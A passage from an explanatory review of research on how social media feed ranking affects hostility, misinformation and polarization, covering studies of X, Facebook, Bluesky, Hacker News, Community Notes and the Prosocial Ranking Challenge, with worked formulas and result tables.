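A post can also clash with people's values without being hostile. A gentle post about keeping up church attendance would clash with the values of many secular liberals, while a vicious one about oil companies would agree with them. Headlines about the study used the word "ragebait", meaning posts written to make people angry, but the researchers measured the values in posts, not the posts' tone or their authors' intentions. The study is better evidence that ranking can go against what people say they care about than of how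 much abuse it shows them. The Twitter and Bluesky comparisons are more direct evidence about abuse.

As a remedy, the researchers suggest a browser extension that reorders a feed by the user's stated values. Epstein concedes in Stanford HAI's account that it could produce feeds that mostly echo a person's tastes, a worry that Milli's re-ranked tweets also raise.

X did not comment on the study, but Bier, the company's former head of product, also blamed the reply predictor for ragebait.

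X's later code suggests that the company has been working on the problem. Mick found that the December 2026 version had an unused rule for posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow. It would cut a post's score by 70 per cent if the post had more than seven reposts per hundred likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this pattern "negativity". The rule is sensible enough, since a high ratio of reposts to likes can mean that a post is getting attention without approval, but it would also catch a useful public warning that people repost without liking.

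### What a chronological baseline leaves out

All three studies compared a ranked feed with a feed of recent or followed posts, a natural choice because X offers users both. But a chronological feed isn't a neutral sample of what people have written.

The chronological Twitter feed contained only tweets from accounts the participant followed, while the ranked feed also included tweets from strangers. Suppose 50 per cent of tweets from followed accounts are angry, 70 per cent of eligible tweets from strangers are angry, and the ranking ignores anger. A ranked feed drawn half from strangers would then be 60 per cent angry, and a researcher would find ten percentage points of amplification even though the ranking did not favour angry tweets. To measure the effect of reordering alone, a researcher could compare followed accounts' tweets ranked by engagement with the same tweets in chronological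 order.

The distinction between the effect of ranking and the effect of showing posts from strangers matters mainly to designers, who could keep either feature and remove the other. It makes little difference to a reader choosing between tabs, because the ranked tab includes both.

A chronological feed also gives more space to people who post more. Suppose someone follows ten accounts. Nine of them each post two calm messages a day, and the tenth posts 18 attacks on a politician. Half of the chronological feed will be attacks. A ranked feed that is also half attacks hasn't amplified them compared with the chronological feed, but it has amplified them fivefold compared with a feed that gave each account equal space. X lowers the score of each further post by the same author, so its ranking might show this reader a smaller share of attacks than the chronological feed does. The Bluesky researchers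 designed a feed to represent people more evenly for this reason.

The third difficulty is that past ranking has already shaped the baseline. People follow accounts they found through a ranked feed. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment on X in which the ranked feed showed people right-wing activists and some people followed them. When those people switched to the chronological feed, the activists' posts still appeared. Authors may also have learned to write for the ranked feed, in which case their angrier posts appear in both feeds.

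Both processes make the chronological feed more like the ranked one, so the measured gap is smaller than the total effect of ranking. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the long-run effect on content may be larger than the one they found. It's hard to say how much larger, because there is no version of Twitter that never had a ranked feed to compare with. The stated-preference feed doesn't solve this problem, since it came from the same twenty tweets.

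The main result still stands. The difference in anger between the Twitter feeds was too consistent to be an accident, and the Bluesky experiment found a difference in the same direction on another network, in another year, and with a formula whose components the researchers knew. But a claim such as "the algorithm increases outrage by 80 per cent" applies only to one formula, compared with one baseline, during a few unusual weeks.

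### Facebook's points for comments and anger

Unlike outside researchers, Facebook could change the ranking for nearly everyone, and it kept internal records of the results. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied many of them, and American newspapers, chiefly The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post, reported on them in 2021.

In 2017 Facebook began to count a reaction emoji, such as "love", "haha" or "angry", as worth five likes. It reasoned that someone who took the trouble to choose an emoji probably cared more about the post. In January 2018 it changed the ranking again to encourage "meaningful social interactions". Facebook had noticed that people were passively watching videos and reading news, and writing less to one another, so it raised the value of comments and reshares. Under the new scheme a like earned 1 point, an emoji or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial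 comment 30, with adjustments for how close the person responding was to the person who posted.

Without those adjustments, a holiday photograph with 200 likes would get 200 points. A post about immigration with 20 likes, ten angry faces and ten long comments would get 20 + 50 + 300 = 370 points from only 40 interactions. The scheme could not distinguish friendly comments from hostile ones.

Facebook's researchers warned that the new ranking was having unhealthy effects on politics and news. Political parties in Europe told the company that it had pushed them towards attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80 per cent. An experiment on a few readers' feeds can't detect this kind of change in what parties post. But the figure is one team's estimate of its own conduct, and the team had an obvious motive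 to blame Facebook.

The evidence on angry reactions is firmer. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. The company reduced the weight of the angry emoji in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that people saw less misinformation and disturbing material and used Facebook about as much as before.

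People could also express anger in comments instead of with the angry emoji, and those comments could still raise a post's score. In 2021 Facebook said it would also start giving less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

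## Whether ranked feeds change readers' attitudes

Readers can see many angry posts without changing their opinions or their feelings about the other party. People with the engagement-ranked feed on Bluesky overestimated how hostile others were, but that doesn't mean they became hostile themselves. To study readers' own attitudes, researchers have altered people's feeds for between a week and six months and then surveyed them. The largest experiments found no detectable change.

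### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Around the November 2020 US presidential election, a team of academics and Meta researchers altered what some consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw. The team published its first results in July 2023.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of users reverse-chronological feeds from 24 September to 23 December. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more untrustworthy ones, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Princeton's public affairs school (Princeton SPIA, 2023) reports no significant change in their affective polarization, issue polarization or political knowledge.

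Guess's team removed every reshared post from some Facebook users' feeds for three months (*Reshares on social media amplify political news*, 2023). These users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. Their opinions didn't detectably change, but they knew less about the news, so reshares had apparently been spreading useful information as well as unreliable news. Removing political advertisements for six weeks before the election also had no detectable effect on polarization, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*.

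In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested whether echo chambers polarize users. Politically like-minded friends, pages and groups supplied about half of what the median American user saw. In an experiment with 23,377 users, the researchers moved posts from these sources lower in a treatment group's feeds, which cut the sources' share of what the group saw from 54 to 36 per cent. The group then saw less uncivil language and less content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. The researchers detected no change in any of eight measures of attitudes and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. If attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

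The change in political content was smaller than those percentages suggest. Only about 7 per cent of the median user's feed was political, and about 55 per cent of that came from like-minded sources. That is roughly four posts in every hundred, so cutting them by a third removes little more than one. Nyhan and colleagues deliberately included non-political posts because these can also signal which side someone is on, but a friend's holiday photographs probably polarize people less than the friend's attacks on the other party. The replacement posts came mostly from sources that leaned neither way, so participants saw only slightly more from the other side.

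In Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*, Neil Malhotra, who worked on the experiments, suggests two other reasons for the lack of change. Political attitudes are "very sticky", he says, and people who find their feed dull may watch cable television or visit other forums, where they could see equally polarizing material.

### Facebook's emergency changes

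Facebook was altering its ranking while the experiments ran. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues didn't report them. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24 per cent after the election. The chronological feed may therefore have looked worse partly because Facebook had temporarily reduced misinformation in the ranked one.

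Guess and colleagues had reported that the untrustworthy share of content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological figure is 100, the ranked figure is 59. If the emergency changes had lowered the ranked figure by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them, so the changes would account for nearly half the gap. This calculation is rough, since the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the emergency changes were probably in place for only part of the experiment. A surge in election rumours may also have hidden some of their effect.

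The effect of the changes on the polarization results is less clear. Nyhan's team measured attitudes only after the election, when Facebook's ranked feed was probably milder than usual, so the experiments might have missed an effect of Facebook's ordinary ranking. But participants had spent nearly six weeks with altered feeds before election day, and many answered a survey within two weeks after it.

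The researchers say in their defence that they never claimed more. They acknowledged in the paper that results might differ with another ranking system, and Malhotra has said that the findings apply only to Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms as they were in autumn 2020. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which reposted a Wall Street Journal report, Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions. The company and its academic partners also said that Meta had no control over the paper's conclusions. Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of *Science*, which published the paper, thought it needed no correction but ran an editorial to tell readers about the concerns.

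That defence is fair, but it makes the experiments weaker evidence on whether ranking in general polarizes people, since they tested one company's feed during an unusual autumn.

Others object to Meta's involvement itself. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* argues that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate. Nyhan and colleagues stress that the academics had the final say over the analysis, took no payment and registered their plans in advance, and that Meta could not block publication. Those safeguards make it unlikely that Meta suppressed an unfavorable result, but they couldn't prevent the company from changing its ranking during the research.

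### Switching X's ranking on and off

Most people in the Meta experiments were already used to ranked feeds, so the experiments could show only the effects of stopping. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the effects of both starting and stopping in the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation. They paid active American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, chosen at random, and 4,965 people finished. Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants had used the ranked feed and the rest had used the chronological one.

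The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. The figures are differences in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
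| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Followed any political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

Every effect of switching ranking on was statistically significant except the one for activists, while no effect of switching it off was significant. Switching ranking on moved an overall index of opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off produced no comparable liberal shift. The index moved 0.02 standard deviations in a conservative direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither change detectably affected a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization (people's feelings about the parties).

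The ranked feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological one (17 per cent against 15) and more posts by political activists (27 per cent against 22). News organisations supplied 11 per cent of the ranked feed, compared with 27 per cent of the chronological one.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people began to follow while using the ranked feed, such as those of conservative activists. Posts from those accounts then appear in the chronological feed too. People who have used the ranked feed for years have probably followed such accounts already, and switching ranking off doesn't unfollow them. Among participants who began on the chronological feed, those who spent the seven-week experiment on "For You" had 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds at the end than those who never switched.

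Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, call this kind of dependence on the past *hysteresis*. They compare it to taking people off a language-learning app for a week. The users would still speak the language, but that wouldn't show the app had taught them nothing.

The explanation is plausible, though the experiment didn't test it fully. Nobody switched ranking on and then off again, so the researchers inferred from the contents of the chronological feeds that the effect lasts. The two columns of the table also describe different groups. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated on average, and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the results, but people who deliberately avoid a ranked feed may differ in ways that no survey recorded. The first column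 is based on only about 1,200 people, and the changes in opinion seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

If Facebook works the same way, switching off its ranking would change little even if ranking had once influenced people a great deal. The Meta results would look the same if ranking had never influenced anyone, so they can't show which is true.

### Moving only the hostile posts

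In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues kept X's ranked feed but moved particular posts within it. In the summer of 2024 they recruited 1,256 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight things, including animosity towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile.

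For the first three days of the ten-day experiment, all participants saw their usual feeds. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of one treatment group and added hostile posts from other participants' feeds to those of another. Control groups kept their usual feeds. Participants rated their feelings from 0 to 100, and the table shows how each treatment group differed from its control group.

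| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger while scrolling | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while scrolling | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Piccardi and colleagues calculate that the differences of about two points equal roughly three years of the long-term rise in American partisan animosity. However, the 95 per cent intervals are wide, and the one for moving posts down runs from a 0.15-point to a 4.06-point increase in warmth. The question also covered only feelings about the other party, which are half of affective polarization. Effects on anger and sadness had faded by the final survey.

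The two treatments had similar effects although they changed exposure by very different amounts. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. Moving hostile posts down removed about 15 of these from view, while the other treatment added about four. The added posts may have been more influential because the researchers chose ones that fitted each reader's politics. The similarity could also be chance, given the wide intervals.

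Switching a whole feed might miss such an effect because it removes fewer hostile posts. In the earlier comparison of Twitter feeds, the hostile share of political tweets was only eight percentage points lower in the chronological feed. Someone who sees 158 posts a day, about 50 of them political, would therefore see about four fewer hostile posts after switching. If warmth changes in proportion to the number of hostile posts, four fewer would raise it by about 0.6 points, which an experiment of this size could hardly detect. (The two studies defined hostility differently, so this is only a rough guide.)

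Switching feeds also changes many other things. Facebook's chronological feed contained fewer uncivil posts but more political and untrustworthy ones, and the effects of these changes might have cancelled each other out. Demoting like-minded sources has a similar drawback, because it removes a friend's harmless posts along with the hostile ones. The platforms also differ. About a third of what Piccardi's participants saw was political, compared with 7 per cent for the median Facebook user, although the researchers excluded people whose feeds contained hardly any politics.

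A week is too short to show whether the effect would last. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-month experiment with 9,386 users on three platforms. Changing which posts people saw also reduced affective polarization in this experiment, though only by about 0.03 standard deviations.

### How many readers see harmful posts

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue that most people see too little harmful material for it to matter much. Their review of research on false and extremist content found that average exposure is low and that a small share of users accounts for most of it. Around the 2016 American election, 1 per cent of Twitter users accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to links from dubious websites. In the second half of 2020, about 6 per cent of YouTube users accounted for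 80 per cent of exposure to extremist channels.

One view is that ranking gets too much of the blame for changing attitudes, and that a person's feed mostly reflects tastes they already had. Only 0.4 per cent of YouTube's recommendations led to extremist channels' videos, and many people who watched those videos subscribed to the channels or followed links from fringe sites.

According to the review, shares are a poor measure of what people see. Fake-news sites received 7 per cent of the clicks on links that Facebook users had shared publicly at least 100 times, but only 2.5 per cent of clicks in a representative sample. Lists of the most shared posts therefore make feeds look worse than they are.

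If harm is this concentrated, it may barely change the average. For example, if ranking made one reader in a hundred more hostile by two standard deviations and left everyone else unchanged, average hostility would rise by 0.02 standard deviations, too little for the Facebook experiments to detect. Budak and colleagues therefore want researchers and platforms to focus on the people who consume the most false and extremist content.

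This case is persuasive for fake news and extremism, but ordinary partisan hostility is much more common. About one in ten posts that Piccardi's participants saw was hostile by a fairly strict definition. Among everyone the researchers screened, including people with little politics in their feeds, an average of 17 per cent of posts were political. If a third of those political posts were hostile, as they were for the participants, then about one in 18 of all posts was hostile. A typical user of X probably sees partisan hostility most days, even if they never see an extremist channel.

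Budak and colleagues, who argue that demand matters more than ranking, also rely partly on the 2020 experiments. They call the chronological-feed experiment the most comprehensive study they know of, so the criticism of its comparison group affects their argument too. Two of them, Brendan Nyhan and Emily Thorson, also worked on the Meta project. They acknowledge that tastes and recommendations shape each other and are hard to separate, and that most of the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe.

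### Changing one feed or every feed

All these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals, while their friends' feeds stayed the same. A participant with a chronological feed could still see a post that a friend had found through ranking and shared.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to an experiment that tests whether high demand for electricity causes blackouts by raising demand at some substations and not others. If the experimenters raise demand at only a few, the grid compensates and none fail. If they raise it at enough substations, the whole grid fails, including the substations they left alone. The two groups of substations look alike in both cases, so the experimenters wrongly conclude that demand has no effect.

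A simple model shows how much an experiment on individuals might miss. Suppose a reader's hostility $h_i$ depends partly on the number of hostile posts in their feed, $x_i$, and partly on the average hostility of the people around them, $\bar{h}$:

$$h_i = \alpha x_i + \lambda \bar{h}$$

Removing one hostile post from a single reader's feed lowers that reader's hostility by $\alpha$, because the average hostility among readers hardly changes. If the platform removes one from everybody's feed, the average falls too, which lowers each person's hostility further, for a total fall of $\alpha/(1-\lambda)$. The true value of $\lambda$ is unknown, but if it were 0.5, changing every feed would have twice the effect that the experiment measured.

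Tom Cunningham, an economist who worked at Facebook and Twitter, argues in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what the Meta experiments measured, since they altered only part of one platform for a short time. He reads them as showing an effect on affective polarization of less than 0.03 standard deviations, so the total would be up to 0.3 or 0.6. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, so social media would account for up to about a quarter or just over half of the rise. He also says the results are consistent with social media having caused all of it, but that would require a multiplier of about 37.

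Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media caused most of the rise. Polarization had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access. Cable television and talk radio also spread a lot of partisan argument.

Simulations can change every feed at once. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. The model estimates which posts each user sees and which of those they retweet. When they gave every simulated user a chronological feed, retweets fell modestly, and users spread them over more accounts. The audiences of different politicians and outlets also overlapped more, in every month studied. An experiment on scattered individuals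 couldn't have measured that overlap, because it depends on everyone's behaviour.

The simulation supports the general point that a change can affect a network without showing up in surveys of individuals. It doesn't show that readers would become less hostile, because it models retweets, not attitudes. It also assumes that the politicians and outlets wouldn't change what they post.

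## Changing what the ranking rewards

The Meta experiments mostly removed something from people's feeds. A site can also keep ranking posts but change what the ranking rewards. To compare the main proposals, suppose someone on a politically mixed site writes a post calling one party's voters idiots. The post gets 90 upvotes, nearly all from supporters of the other party, and 200 comments, most of them angry. It would do fairly well on a site that ranks by vote score, and better in a feed that rewards replies.

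### Hacker News's penalty for long arguments

Hacker News treats a pile of comments as a warning. Shirriff (2013), in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, worked out the site's rules by recording its top 60 stories every minute for several days. The basic formula was

$$\text{score} = \frac{(\text{votes} - 1)^{0.8}}{(\text{age in hours} + 2)^{1.8}} \times \text{penalty}$$

The site multiplied each story's score by a penalty factor, which was 1 for an ordinary story and so had no effect. For a story with at least 40 comments and more comments than votes, the published code lowered the factor to (votes ÷ comments)², though Shirriff suspected that the live site used the cube.

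Squaring the ratio would leave the post about idiots with (90 ÷ 200)², or about a fifth, of its score, so it would rank as if it had 13 votes. The penalty starts so abruptly that a single comment can push a story far down the ranking. A story with 30 votes and 39 comments keeps its full score, but a 40th comment cuts it by 44 per cent. Shirriff saw an article about Chromebook laptops fall from 5th place to 22nd when it received its 40th comment.

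*Tell HN*, a user's post on the site, explains the reasoning. People in a quarrel can keep commenting, but each of them can upvote the story only once, so the comments outnumber the votes. This also happens in friendly threads where many people offer suggestions and few think to upvote, and *Tell HN* links to one that apparently sank for this reason. Moderators correct some of these mistakes. The moderator dang wrote that staff review the stories the software catches and turn the penalty off if there is no flame war.

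The penalty also falls on the article when the trouble is in the comments. *How Hacker News stays interesting* (2019) reports a moderator's explanation of why an essay had dropped down the page. The moderator said that a manual penalty, the automatic detector and users' flags had all played a part, and that they were mainly aimed at the kind of discussion such articles produce. A careful article on religion can therefore lose readers because other people can't discuss religion calmly. None of these accounts measures whether the site's discussions improved.

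### Approval from people who usually disagree

Bridging-based ranking would hold back the post about idiots because its support comes from one side. The best-known system of this kind ranks corrections to posts on X. Volunteers called contributors write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. According to X, the public sees a note only if enough contributors with different points of view rate it as helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* has a similar rule, under which people who disagreed about earlier notes must agree about a new one.

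Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was Twitter's original name for the system, set out the method. The software doesn't ask contributors about their politics, but infers their viewpoints from how they have rated other notes. It predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The constant $\mu$ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and $i_u$ is how lenient the rater is. The viewpoint factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ are positive at one end of the spectrum and negative at the other, so their product raises the prediction when the rater and the note lean the same way. The note's own term, $i_n$, is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain. In the 2022 version, the public saw a note if $i_n$ was at least 0.40.

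Suppose $\mu$ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient ($i_u = 0$), and left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters +1. Nine left-wing raters find note A helpful and one right-wing rater doesn't. The model fits these ratings exactly if the note's viewpoint is −0.5 and its own term is 0.3. It then predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the right. Four of the five raters on each side find note B helpful. Both sides average 0.8, so the note's viewpoint is 0 and its own term is 0.6.

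The software also has to avoid reading too much into a handful of ratings. It therefore chooses the terms that minimise the prediction errors plus a charge for large values:

$$\sum (r_{un} - \hat{r}_{un})^2 + 0.15\,(i_u^2 + i_n^2 + \mu^2) + 0.03\,(f_u^2 + f_n^2)$$

Because the charge on $i_n$ is five times the charge on the viewpoint factors, the model attributes approval to shared viewpoint whenever it can. This matters most for a note like C in the table, which ten left-wing raters unanimously like and nobody else has rated. The ratings can't show whether it is excellent or merely partisan, and the charges settle the question against it. (The table applies the charges to each rating and keeps the raters' own terms fixed.)

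| Note | Left-wing raters who found it helpful | Right-wing raters who found it helpful | Overall approval | Note's own term | Public sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 90% | 0.24 | No |
| B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.52 | Yes |
| C | 10 of 10 | – | 100% | 0.13 | No |

Twitter's earlier rule required 84 per cent of raters to find a note helpful. It would have published A and C and withheld B.

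Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, tested the notes in surveys of its users. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw the tweet alone. Notes chosen by the 84 per cent rule reduced agreement by 22 per cent. The new method's notes also seemed more helpful to both parties, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. But the team used this survey to choose among several algorithms, and the one that scores best in such a comparison usually looks better than it is. In a new survey the following April, the reduction for the new method was 26 per cent, although that survey included some notes that fell short of the threshold for publication.

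Requiring agreement has a drawback. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, point out that the public sees only a small proportion of proposed notes, and often sees them late, because ratings from both sides take time to arrive. An accurate note may never appear if one side dislikes it. A feed that ranked posts this way would push down a well-argued case for higher taxes along with the post about idiots. This seems a bigger problem for posts than for notes, since people on both sides can often agree that a date or a quotation is wrong, while many good posts are written to defend one side.

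### Whether corrected authors change

Earlier research found that a published note reduces the spread of the post it corrects and makes the author more likely to delete it. Chuai and colleagues asked whether authors then write fewer misleading posts. They compared 29,049 posts on X that received a published note with 28,886 similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared, and followed the 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after.

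After a first correction, the authors' output was 0.1 per cent below the comparison group's, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.7 to +2.6. Over the first four days, the number of posts that a language model judged misleading rose by 3.8 per cent, with an interval from −0.7 to +8.4. The data are therefore compatible with no change, but any improvement was probably very small.

Among the quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material, output rose by 10.2 per cent and misleading posts by 8.3 per cent. The rise in misleading posts was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The misleading share of these accounts' posts didn't detectably change, so they seem to have posted more of everything. The study was observational, and it left out accounts that X had suspended or whose owners had deleted them.

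This suggests that authors may not improve once a site stops rewarding their worst posts, but the evidence is indirect. A note affects one post, often after most people have seen it, whereas a new ranking rule would change the audience for everything an author writes.

### Adjusting votes for exposure

Another proposal addresses the role of luck in which posts get seen. *Paper Skygest* (2026) found that even in a Bluesky feed of research papers, users' rates of liking and reposting depended heavily on how high a post appeared. In *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, Wang and Singhal (2026) looked for posts with identical text by different authors in 1,366 public Bluesky feeds. In a third of the matched sets, one copy made a feed's top 50 and another didn't. Authors new to a feed usually lost to authors it had shown before, even when the new author had more followers.

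A site can correct for this by ranking posts on likes per view. To avoid trusting a tiny sample, it pulls every post towards the average rate $r$ until it has more evidence:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{likes} + k r}{\text{views} + k}$$

Suppose 2 per cent of views lead to a like on average. One post has 40 likes from 4,000 views, and another has 4 likes from 50 views. With $k$ at 10, they score 1.0 and 7.0 per cent, so the second post ranks far higher. With $k$ at 1,000, they score 1.2 and 2.3 per cent. The second post still ranks higher, but its few early likes count for much less.

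Exposure adjustment would do little about the post that calls voters idiots. Dividing by views corrects for how many people saw a post but not for how many of them voted, so a post still gains by provoking a larger share of its viewers to vote.

A registered trial on a Bluesky feed called Graze Trending News is meant to test such rules. It divides about 9,000 users among nine separate "worlds", much like the music experiment. Three worlds rank news by weighted interactions. The other six divide those interactions by views, and three of these six apply more smoothing. The researchers first expected the adjustment to make a post's success less arbitrary, but they later revised the plan and now suspect that spreading attention more evenly may make success more arbitrary. The registry entry of 22 June 2026 listed the trial as in development and contains no results. It scheduled the new rankings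 for 23 June to 23 September and the end of the trial for March 2027.

### Ranking by users' stated values

Milli's team re-ranked tweets by asking people about each one, which nobody would put up with for long. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, asked people about their values instead. They used the same list of 19 values as the study of X's feed by Epstein and colleagues. A language model labels the values each post expresses, and users say how much they want to see of each value. In outline, a post's score is

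$$\text{score} = \sum_v w_v\, x_v$$

where $x_v$ is how strongly the post expresses value $v$ and $w_v$ is the weight the user has given it. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) mentions a similar system by Kolluri and colleagues with 78 dimensions, including wisdom and usefulness.

The post about idiots would then probably rank lower for a reader who asks for more tolerance and less dominance, but it might rank higher for a reader with other priorities.

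In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed participants their own X feed in two unlabelled orders, X's own and one based on the participants' values. People could tell them apart, but less easily when they had adjusted several values at once. Across 188 feeds, the two orders had an average rank correlation of 0.06. If there are no ties, that means any two posts appeared in the same order in both rankings about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The method clearly changes a feed a great deal, but being able to recognise the new order doesn't show that people prefer it.

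In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), twenty Americans aged 19 to 24 put together a news feed for an imaginary person. They favoured accuracy and diversity, and judged the results better and more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. However, they were rating their own work, and the researchers had picked only people whose behaviour differed from their stated wishes. The study doesn't show that such people would keep reading the feed they judged better.

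### Five rankers on three platforms

A language model can also judge a post directly, before anybody has reacted to it. The largest test of this is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge by Stray and colleagues, which included the six-month experiment that slightly reduced affective polarization. The organisers held a competition for new ranking rules, or "rankers", and a panel judged the entries. Three of the rankers tested came from the competition, and the organisers added two more that used classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, which also paid part of the cost of testing them.

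| Ranker | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved constructive posts and comments up |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved toxic or outraged ones down |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied party stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value |
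| Add News | Added stories from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed |

The first two names are a little misleading, because those rankers checked for a constructive style, not for approval from people who usually disagree. Diverse Approval came closer to bridging-based ranking, but it used a model's predictions of each party's reaction, whereas Community Notes uses real ratings.

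Participants installed a Chrome extension that sent the first few dozen posts on Facebook, X or Reddit to the researchers' server and displayed what the server returned. The server delayed every feed by the same half-second, including the control group's, so a slower feed couldn't explain any difference. About 255,000 people began the screening survey, 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the study. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025. In the week before the presidential election, 5,700 people answered a survey, and 3,739 answered another before the inauguration.

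The table compares each ranker with the control group. The first two columns are in standard deviations, and the others are in minutes of active use a day. "Experience" combines answers to questions such as whether people had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world.

| Ranker | Polarization | Experience | X | Facebook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 | −0.30 | −0.19 |
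| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.016 | +0.48 | −0.37 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 | +0.36 | −0.46 | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.068 | +0.19 | −0.38 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | −0.027 | −0.038 | +0.32 | −0.37 | −0.20 |

Polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations overall. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points, from about 40 on a 100-point scale. Roughly half of the change seems to have come from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, which not everyone would consider an improvement. Trust in other people rose slightly. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for political violence.

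The overall figures for time call for some caution because they are almost identical to those the paper reports for the two Jigsaw rankers alone. A simple average of the five rankers would be +0.13 minutes on X, −0.29 on Facebook and −0.12 on Reddit. The statistical model may have weighted the rankers unequally because they started on different dates, or one of the tables may contain a mistake. The directions are the same either way.

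### Promoting constructive posts and demoting toxic ones

The two Jigsaw rankers differed only in their formulas, so comparing them comes close to testing whether demotion matters. Uprank Bridging scored each post by $C$, the average of six classifiers for reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. The other ranker used

$$C - \tfrac{1}{2}P - \tfrac{1}{2}T$$

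Here $P$ covers manipulative or divisive rhetoric, including fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and $T$ covers toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity.

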